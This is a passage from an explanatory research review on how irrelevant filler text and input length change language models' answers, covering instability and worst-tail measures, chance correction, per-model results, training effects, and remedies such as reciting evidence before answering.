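Their main filler is pseudo-words, random strings of three to eight lowercase letters such as "grfogdm". They discarded strings that are real English words and joined the rest into ten texts of 10,000 tokens (about 21,000 characters) each. They placed each text before the question as a separate message, so the question always came last.

Pseudo-words contain no facts or rival answers. But pages of them are as unusual an input as thousands of spaces, so a model may react to the strangeness rather than the length.

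The 1,690 questions came from four benchmarks:

- 500 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions;
- 190 from GPQA-Diamond, the science questions that Rodionov and colleagues also used;
- 500 from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which most models fail;
- 500 from SimpleQA Verified, short factual questions that a model has to answer from memory.

Each model answered every question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, twice after each of the ten texts. The models reasoned as little as their settings allowed, and the prompt asked for an answer with a brief explanation.

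### Two measures of change

Let $s_{i0}$ be the probability that a model answers question $i$ correctly without filler, and $s_{ij}$ the probability after filler text $j$. With $M = 10$ texts, the change on that question is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} s_{ij} - s_{i0}$$

The usual average change, $\Delta$, is the mean of $\Delta_i$ over all $N$ questions, so gains and losses cancel. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang add a measure called instability, which ignores the signs:

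$$\mathrm{INS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

They also measure worst-tail degradation, the average loss among the tenth of questions that suffered most:

$$\mathrm{WTD} = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} \Delta_{(\ell)}, \qquad m = \left\lceil \frac{N}{10} \right\rceil$$

Here $\Delta_{(1)}$ is the change on the worst-affected question, $\Delta_{(2)}$ is the change on the next worst, and so on. The brackets around $N/10$ mean rounding up.

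Suppose a model answers four questions, always giving the same answer in the same condition:

| Question | Correct without filler | Correct with filler | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| B | 100% | 0% | −100 |
| C | 0% | 100% | +100 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average is 50% in both conditions, but two of the four answers have changed. Instability is (0 + 100 + 100 + 0)/4, or 50 points. A tenth of four questions rounds up to one, so the worst-tail loss is the 100 points lost on question B.

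### Subtracting chance

Real models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy on two sets of 20 answers will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if the input stays the same. Instability includes these chance differences, and the worst tenth will include questions that scored badly by chance.

Individual answers often change even when a test is repeated under the same conditions. According to *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two identical runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), changing the examples in the prompt flipped 11.4% of GPT-5.5's judgments, but repeating the test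 with no changes flipped 9.1%.

To estimate how much chance contributes, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang used only the answers given without filler. For each question, they drew one group of answers at random to stand for the condition without filler and ten more groups to stand for the filler texts. Any difference between these groups is due to sampling. They repeated the draw 1,000 times, calculated both measures each time, and subtracted the averages from the measured values. For GPT-5.4 on MMLU-Pro, the subtraction reduced the worst-tail loss from 36.8 points to 26.2. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA, chance accounted for more than half of the measured loss of 28.9 points.

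The correction probably subtracts too much. On GPQA, the corrected instability of gpt-oss-120b is 1.2 points, but its average accuracy fell by 2.1 points. The true instability must be at least 2.1 points, because the average absolute change across questions can't be smaller than the change in average accuracy. A second method avoids the subtraction by using half of the answers to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the loss on them. It gave a larger loss than the corrected figure in 31 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark.

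### Results for eight models

Each cell gives the average change in accuracy, then instability, then the worst-tail loss, all in percentage points. The last two are corrected for chance.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | HLE | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 / 2.4 / 10.0 | +0.6 / 4.9 / 12.2 | 0.0 / 1.4 / 4.3 | −0.9 / 2.4 / 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 / 4.6 / 26.2 | −0.8 / 6.2 / 21.7 | −1.5 / 3.1 / 18.8 | +0.4 / 2.3 / 7.4 |
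| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 19.7 | −0.9 / 5.6 / 22.7 | −0.2 / 1.0 / 5.4 | −0.7 / 3.1 / 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.2 / 4.8 / 15.9 | −0.2 / 3.0 / 7.7 | −0.2 / 1.2 / 4.2 | −5.9 / 6.9 / 27.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | +0.1 / 5.4 / 21.4 | +0.6 / 6.6 / 22.7 | −1.1 / 2.5 / 15.6 | −0.4 / 4.7 / 20.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 / 8.3 / 47.3 | −3.0 / 11.3 / 53.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 / 12.2 | −1.8 / 9.6 / 51.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.6 / 3.6 / 15.3 | −2.1 / 1.2 / 8.5 | −0.2 / 0.8 / 3.3 | −0.5 / 1.8 / 9.2 |
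| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +2.3 / 5.9 / 17.6 | +8.5 / 13.6 / 21.5 | +0.7 / 3.1 / 10.6 | −2.0 / 7.0 / 34.4 |

GPT-5.5's average changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Most older closed models also had small average losses when the input was padded with spaces. But on each model's worst-affected tenth of questions, GPT-5.5 lost up to 12.2 points and GPT-5.4 up to 26.2. The low figures on HLE are less informative, because a score of 4% to 13% can't fall far.

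A worst tenth always exists, so a loss there doesn't by itself show that filler makes a model worse. Filler that helped and harmed equally often would also produce one. Instability is the sum of the average gain and the average loss per question, and the average change is the difference between them, so the two parts can be separated:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\mathrm{INS} + \Delta}{2}, \qquad \text{loss} = \frac{\mathrm{INS} - \Delta}{2}$$

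The results are rough because the correction for chance is imperfect. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-5.5 gains about 1.4 points and loses about 1.1, so the two nearly cancel. GPT-5.4 gains 1.3 points and loses about 3.4, and Mistral Large 3 gains 2.4 and loses 6.0. On SimpleQA, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains 0.5 points and loses 6.4, so the average does show the harm.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy on GPQA instead rose from 57.2% to 65.7% with 10,000 tokens of gibberish in the input. Answers that changed from wrong to right added about 11 points, and answers that changed from right to wrong subtracted 2.6. Nobody has explained this result. The filler may have led the model to write longer explanations, which could be checked by counting the tokens in its answers.

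Whether accuracy "still falls" depends on the model and on what counts as a fall. For GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the average provides almost no evidence that longer input lowers accuracy. But irrelevant input did change some of its answers in the experiment, some from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. These changes still matter to someone who needs one particular answer, or to an agent that acts on each answer before producing the next.

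### Which questions change

The changes are repeatable within a model. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang split GPT-5.4's answers on MMLU-Pro into two halves and calculated the change on each question from each half. The two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.73. Between different models, the average correlation was 0.00, and the worst-affected tenth of questions for one model overlapped with that for another barely more than two random tenths would. It is therefore not possible to tell from a question's wording whether filler will make a model fail it.

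The model's uncertainty is slightly more informative. Its answers tended to change more on questions that it had answered inconsistently without filler, with a correlation of 0.21 after correction for shared chance errors. But those answers were about as likely to improve as to get worse.

GPT-5.4's errors also suggest that failure to find the question isn't the main problem. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang took questions on which GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by more than 20 points and had GPT-5.5 classify pairs of right and wrong answers. Where filler had hurt accuracy on MMLU-Pro, 61.6% of the errors were wrong calculations and only 6.3% came from solving the wrong problem. If the model were missing parts of the question, it should have solved the wrong problem more often. On HLE that share was 19.4%, so misreading may matter more there.

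In one example, GPT-5.4 had to compute 22 / 2 + 9. Without filler, it first chose the option "19", then worked out that the sum was 20 and changed its choice. With filler, it made the same first choice but wrote that 11 + 9 = 19 and didn't correct it.

### From ten tokens to ten thousand

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang repeated the MMLU-Pro test with 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words to find out how much filler it takes to change answers. Even 10 tokens produced some instability and a loss in the worst tenth. This loss kept growing up to 10,000 tokens for GPT-5.4 but levelled off after 100 for GPT-5.5.

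The 10-token condition controls for the effect of adding any text at all, since ten tokens hardly lengthen the input. Any harm it causes can't be due to spreading attention over thousands of tokens or to an unusual distance within the input. GPT-5.5's worst-tail loss therefore seems to come mostly from the presence of irrelevant text. GPT-5.4 shows the same effect and a further loss that depends on the amount of irrelevant text.

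GPT-5.5's early levelling-off resembles the limit of about 50 tokens in *The Intrusion Pathway*. In those experiments, the correct answer's logit fell by about the same amount whether the irrelevant text came after the question or in the middle of it, which also suggests that the text itself caused the drop, rather than its position. Other fillers cause harm only above a minimum length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, 4,096 tokens of whitespace caused a 23-point loss in a small model, but 2,048 tokens caused no such loss.

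Longer filler also affected different questions than shorter filler did. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 and 100 tokens of filler had a correlation of 0.59, but those caused by 10 and 10,000 tokens had a correlation of only 0.08. For GPT-5.5, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.24.

The higher figures are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang probably compared every filler length with the same 20 answers to the bare question. If so, a chance error in those answers shifts the measured changes for any two lengths in the same direction, and two fillers with no effect would show a correlation of about 0.5. The low figures don't have this problem, because the shared error could only have raised them. So 10,000 tokens must do more to GPT-5.4 than strengthen the effect of 10 tokens.

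Changing the kind of filler made less difference to which questions were affected than changing its length. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also tried randomly chosen tokens, web pages, and 20 earlier exchanges in which the model had answered other questions. On MMLU-Pro, the changes that different fillers caused in GPT-5.4 had an average correlation of 0.37, even though the web pages are ordinary English and the pseudo-words are gibberish. The correlation between short and long texts of the same pseudo-words was only 0.08. The comparison supports an effect of length, but it covers only one model and one benchmark.

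The size of the changes depended on the kind of filler. The earlier exchanges caused the most instability, probably because their format matched the real question. Testing web pages as filler at all four lengths would show whether GPT-5.4's growing loss is specific to gibberish.

### Reasoning effort and training

Most of these results come from models that weren't allowed to reason before answering. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from none to low, both its instability and its worst-tail loss on MMLU-Pro dropped sharply, nearly to GPT-5.5's level. Its accuracy without filler rose from 81.2% to 87.9%, and its average loss fell from 2.1 points to 0.6.

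Raising reasoning effort from medium to high didn't reliably help, and it didn't reduce either model's worst-tail loss. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

Asking a model to think step by step had a similar effect. On MMLU-Pro, this instruction cut GPT-4.1's instability from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail loss from 19.7 to 6.4. On SimpleQA, the worst-tail loss fell only from 11.8 to 7.6, perhaps because writing out steps doesn't help much with recalling a fact. Without the instruction, the models often stated an answer before explaining it, so some of the instability may come from answering first.

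The filler didn't consistently shorten the reasoning. At high effort, gpt-oss-120b used 20% fewer reasoning tokens after the pseudo-words, whereas GPT-5.4 used 10% more.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that instability also grew during training, as Olmo-3-7B-Instruct learned to answer questions from the original MMLU. They tested published intermediate versions of this open model with 1,000 tokens of filler. They read the probability of the correct option directly from the model, so these figures contain no sampling noise. Some of the growth is unavoidable, because an early version was right only 25.4% of the time, which is about chance, and so had few correct answers to lose.

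That explanation doesn't cover the later stages. Fine-tuning on example responses barely changed Olmo's accuracy but made it considerably less stable, and training on preferences between responses made it less stable again. Comparing finished models with their base versions, before such training, gives the same picture:

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, finished | Worst-tail loss, base | Worst-tail loss, finished |
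|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5% | 73.8% | 13.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5% | 78.5% | 24.5 | 40.7 |

Qwen's accuracy hardly rose, so having more correct answers to lose can't explain its larger loss. Later training may make a model assign a higher probability to the option it chooses. The probability would then change more when its answer switches from one option to another.

The choice of training data also seems to matter. Further training of the same early version of Olmo on mathematics and code lowered the worst-tail loss from 17.7 to 16.1 points, while training it on general question answering raised the loss to 20.0. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that irrelevant documents lowered a base model's scores on factual questions by a relative 30% to 40%, and that training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. Those documents were distractors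 rather than neutral filler, and the report gives only averages.

### Newer models and longer inputs

Ten thousand tokens is a short input for models that accept a million. Some tests of models from the first half of 2026 use longer inputs, but they report only averages. Zhang, Huang and colleagues extended their test of school mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. All four models still solved 94% to 100% of the problems when 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of worked solutions to other problems came first.

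MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 32 points lower with the real problem in the middle of 64,000 tokens of worked solutions than with it at the end, while the other three models' scores differed by no more than 4 points. When the filler was unanswered questions, every model lost between 16 and 56 points in the middle position. These losses are weak evidence about the effect of length, because the filler may make it unclear which question to answer. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the real problem at the end restored accuracy to within 4 points of its level when the problem appeared only at the end.

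In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) removed irrelevant text from inputs of up to 32,000 tokens instead of adding it. The task was BABILong, which hides the facts needed for a simple reasoning question in passages from books. Cutting the inputs to a quarter of their length raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.933 to 0.950 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.725 to 0.733. Neither change was significant. A quarter of the items had no filler to remove, which would reduce any average benefit.

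The closest evidence for models released since the summer comes from a much harder task. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) gave models descriptions of real scientific papers and their references, then asked questions such as whether a chain of citations connects two papers. The inputs were padded with code, essays, books, encyclopedia text or unrelated citations. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change significantly between 200,000 and 922,000 tokens.

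A comparison that starts at 200,000 tokens can't reveal a loss that appears within the first few thousand, as many did in other experiments. Some of the questions were also too hard for a loss to show. When the chain contained 16 or 32 papers, the GPT-5.6 models did no better than guessing on yes/no questions, mostly because they answered "no".

Nobody appears to have published a test that adds filler to a fixed reasoning problem for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4. Nor has anyone measured changes on individual questions, with repeated answers and a correction for chance, at the input lengths these models accept. GPT-5.5's average scores were stable, so 10,000 tokens of neutral filler probably won't lower its successors' averages much, but those scores don't show what several hundred thousand tokens would do.

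## Shortening the input as a remedy and as a test

Most of the experiments so far lengthen a short input and measure how far accuracy falls. Du and colleagues also tried the reverse, having the model cut a long input down to its evidence before answering. They present this as both a remedy and support for their claim about length, since removing the cause of a loss should restore accuracy. Accuracy did recover in their main test, but removing thousands of tokens of essays from an input changes more than its length.

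### Recite first, then solve

The remedy takes three steps:

1. The model receives the long input with an instruction to copy out everything relevant to the question.
2. A new prompt combines the copied text with the question.
3. The model answers the new prompt without seeing the long input, as if the user had opened a new chat.

One GSM8K problem concerns Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for 2 dollars each, and the question is how much she earns a day. The padded version would start with this description and some worked steps, such as 16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs, followed by thousands of tokens of essays and then the question. The model first copies out the description and the steps. A second prompt contains only that copy and the question, so the model has little left to do except multiply 9 by 2.

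Du and colleagues tested this on Mistral-7B, with essays as filler. Gains are in percentage points, and the last column shows the remedy's gain with filler minus its gain without it.

| Essay filler | Direct answer | Recite, then solve | Gain | Gain minus 5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.6% | 76.2% | 5.6 | |
| 3,750 tokens | 49.3% | 71.4% | 22.1 | 16.5 |
| 7,500 tokens | 43.4% | 66.7% | 23.3 | 17.7 |
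| 15,000 tokens | 41.6% | 69.1% | 27.5 | 21.9 |
| 26,250 tokens | 35.5% | 66.7% | 31.2 | 25.6 |

Reciting first raised Mistral's score by 31.2 points at 26,250 tokens, nearly doubling it. It also raised the score by 5.6 points when there was no extra length to remove, so part of the gain must have another source. Subtracting those 5.6 points leaves 25.6, or 82% of the gain. The essays lowered Mistral's score by 35.1 points when it answered directly and by 9.5 points when it recited first, which is the same 25.6-point difference.

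The subtraction is valid only if whatever helped at zero filler helps equally at every length. The gain at zero filler is odd, because a perfect copy of an unpadded problem makes the second prompt nearly identical to the first. It may have come from a change in layout, or from working that Mistral added while copying.

The 5.6-point rise may also be due to chance, because the sample may have been small. The five scores with the remedy match 32, 30, 28, 29 and 28 correct answers out of 42 to within a tenth of a point. With 42 problems, each score would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so a 5.6-point rise could easily be chance, though a 31-point gain would still be too large. A small sample would also explain why the remedy scored 9.5 points lower with 7,500 tokens of essays than with none. Mistral could recite 96.6% of the problems exactly at that length, so faulty copies should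 account for only about 3 of the 9.5 points.

The second test used GPT-4o on two question sets from RULER, a collection of long-input tests. Each input contains many documents, and the answer is in one or more of them. When asked what type of film both *500 Years Later* and *Manson* are, the model first copies out the documents about the two films, then answers "Documentary film" from those alone.

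| Input length | QA1, direct | QA1, recite first | QA2, direct | QA2, recite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 90.4% | 92.2% | 71.2% | 73.2% |
| 8,000 tokens | 87.2% | 89.8% | 71.4% | 74.0% |
| 16,000 tokens | 88.8% | 89.8% | 69.4% | 72.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 87.8% | 88.6% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| 64,000 tokens | 87.8% | 88.4% | 67.0% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 tokens | 88.2% | 88.2% | 63.2% | 65.4% |

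The remedy raised 11 of the 12 scores, by at most 4 points, and lowered none. But it did little to reduce the decline with length. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 8.0 points on QA2 when it answered directly and 7.8 when it recited first. On QA1, it lost 2.2 points when it answered directly and 4.0 when it recited first. GPT-4o still has to pick the right documents out of the full input before it can copy them, and it probably makes more mistakes as the number of documents grows. These results therefore support the claim about length much less than Mistral's do.

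Both models date from 2024, so neither result shows how much a current model would gain.

### From the remedy to the cause

If Mistral recites the evidence faithfully, the second prompt is the short version of the problem, and Du and colleagues had already measured how well Mistral does on that. The recovery shows that Mistral can extract the evidence itself in a form it can use. It helps much less to explain why the padded version is harder, because any theory in which something in the long input hurts performance predicts the same recovery.

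Distraction is one such theory, since the remedy removes the essays' content as well as their length. For a rough comparison, Mistral lost 12.2 points on GSM8K in an earlier experiment that put 26,250 spaces before the evidence and the question directly after it. That is less than half of the 25.6 points that remain after the subtraction, so the rest may well come from removing the essays' content or the distance between evidence and question. Trying the remedy with spaces as filler would have been a better test of length, but Du and colleagues report no such test.

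Cutting text can also help when the input isn't long. In *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, Diehl and Lim (2026) gave a model the titles of ten or twenty paragraphs and let it choose which to read. A fresh call to the same model then answered the question using only those paragraphs, without the notes and conclusions the model had written while searching. For comparison, another call received all the paragraphs in the same format.

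Answering from the selection raised F1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, one of the three question sets, by 5.6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6.2 for GPT-4.1 mini. It lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score on HotpotQA by 3.1 points, and the other three differences were inconclusive. Ten encyclopedia paragraphs are already a short input, so the gains on 2WikiMultiHopQA probably come from leaving out distractors rather than from reducing length.

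The remedy also separates copying the relevant text from solving the problem. Whitecross and Rahimi showed that a model can copy an entry on request and still fail to copy it while solving a problem. If Mistral has the same weakness, a separate copying step would help it even if length did no harm to its reasoning. Restating a problem may also help by itself, as it did when Leviathan and colleagues repeated whole prompts, though the effect was neutral to slightly positive once models were allowed to reason. They also observe that reasoning models often learn to repeat parts of the user's request unprompted, so newer models may already apply some of the remedy.

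### Reciting with the long input still there

Having the model recite the evidence and then answer with the long input still in its context would separate these explanations. The table shows where that condition fits among Mistral's scores at 26,250 tokens of essays.

| | Long input present | Long input absent |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 35.5% | 70.6% |
| Recite, then answer | not reported | 66.7% |

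If the missing score were close to 35.5%, the improvement would come from removing the long input and not from reciting alone, whereas a score close to 66.7% would mean that removal was unnecessary. Repeating the comparison with neutral text in place of the essays would then show how much of any benefit from removal is due to length.

Du and colleagues could fill this gap by scoring the answers that followed the recitations in their test. Rodionov and colleagues compared keeping filler with removing it before a second check. Removing it clearly helped only one of their two models.

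*ReContext* (Zhao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) came close to the missing condition. Its method leaves an input of 128,000 tokens in place and copies a few of its sentences to just before the question. To choose them, it measures how much attention the last eight tokens of the prompt give to each earlier token and selects the sentences around the highest-scoring tokens. It then repeats the selection with the copies already in the prompt. The copies add fewer than 128 tokens.

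They compared this with two methods that shorten the model's input. DAC deletes less important text, and A-MEM stores the material in an external memory and fetches what seems relevant. The table shows each model's average accuracy over eight datasets.

| Model | Full input | Full input with copied evidence | Compressed input (DAC) | External memory (A-MEM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
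| Qwen3-8B | 28.8% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.6% | 34.9% | 25.1% | 30.5% |

Copying the evidence raised all three averages, although it made the inputs slightly longer. So repeating the evidence next to the question can help a model even when the input isn't shortened. Compression did not help the two Qwen models and lowered Llama's average by 5.5 points. But in a smaller test with 64,000-token inputs, compression helped almost as much as copying.

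This doesn't show that shortening is useless. The three methods choose their text in different ways, and DAC may have failed only because it deleted sentences that mattered. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model does better when it answers from the copied sentences alone, as Du and colleagues did. Each study therefore lacks half of the comparison, and their models and tasks differ too much to combine the results. Zhao and colleagues also didn't pad a fixed problem. They used questions about long documents, where finding the evidence is much of the task.

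Whitecross and Rahimi also kept the long input present, but trained models to copy evidence in the middle of an answer. When the model opens a quotation, the software restricts it to words that continue an exact passage from the input or from its own earlier output, so it can't misquote. On RULER, the trained version of Qwen2.5-7B beat the original by 6.8 points at 4,000 tokens and by 16.1 at 128,000. Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.0 points at 4,000 tokens and 24.2 at 128,000, where the original had scored 42.2%.

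These gains grow with length, which suggests that copying can offset some of the harm even while all the text remains in the input. But the models also went through reinforcement learning on 20,000 examples, mostly with inputs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens, which may have improved them in other ways. The trained Qwen model gained 5.2 points on short mathematics problems, and both models improved at counting votes in a long list, a task that requires no copying.

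Advice to chatbot users resembles the original remedy more closely. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) recommends asking a confused model to consolidate everything it has been told, then starting a new conversation with the result. The new conversation is shorter, but it also gathers scattered instructions and drops the model's earlier mistakes, so any improvement has several possible causes. In a test with 30 programming scenarios, *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) found that isolating a side task in its own branch cut the context by 58.1% but raised the rated quality of responses by only 2.5%.

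### Evidence that the recitation misses

A model that answers from its own recitation can't use anything it failed to copy. Let $r$ be the share of questions for which the recitation contains all the evidence, $a_S$ the accuracy on short prompts that contain it, and $a_L$ the accuracy on the full input. If the model never answers correctly without the evidence, the remedy scores $r\,a_S$. It then beats the full input only when

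$$r > \frac{a_L}{a_S}$$

For Mistral at 26,250 tokens, this ratio is 35.5/70.6, so the remedy helps if the model recites the evidence in just over half of all cases. GPT-4o scored 88.2% on QA1 with 128,000 tokens. If we use its best score with the remedy, 92.2%, as an estimate of $a_S$, it would have to copy the right documents about 96% of the time just to match its score without the remedy. Lucky guesses lower both thresholds somewhat. The better a model handles long inputs, the less the remedy can help. A model like GPT-5.5, whose average accuracy barely changed with 10,000 tokens of neutral filler, would gain almost nothing at that length.

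Du and colleagues left the open models out of the RULER test because failed retrieval pushed their scores below what they scored by answering directly.

Asking again rarely helps when evidence is missing. Diehl and Lim looked at the wrong answers the model gave when it had not read every paragraph it needed. Repeating the final call with the same paragraphs corrected 1.36% of these answers, while adding the missing paragraphs corrected 26.84%.

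Even a strong model can discard sentences it needs when it has to shorten a text heavily. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, had GPT-6 Luna judge which sentences of a paragraph were needed to answer a question, and then kept only a quarter of the sentences. The model answered 77% of the items correctly from the selected sentences, 67% from a random quarter and 89% from the full paragraph. Answering "no" every time would score about 56%, so replacing the full paragraph with the selection lowered the model's lead over that strategy by roughly a third. The selection included only half of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence.

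The paragraphs had 6 to 20 sentences, so the experiment could show the harm from cutting text but not the benefit of shortening a long input. It was also stricter than the remedy because it fixed how much text could be kept, whereas the remedy lets the model copy any amount.

Yao and colleagues then asked other questions about the same paragraphs. For these, sentences chosen for the first question were no more useful than sentences chosen at random (67% accuracy versus 68%). An AI agent that trims its input as it works could have the same problem, because it usually doesn't know what it will need next. It can avoid this by storing the full text and making a new selection for each question, but then it has to read the long input again every time.
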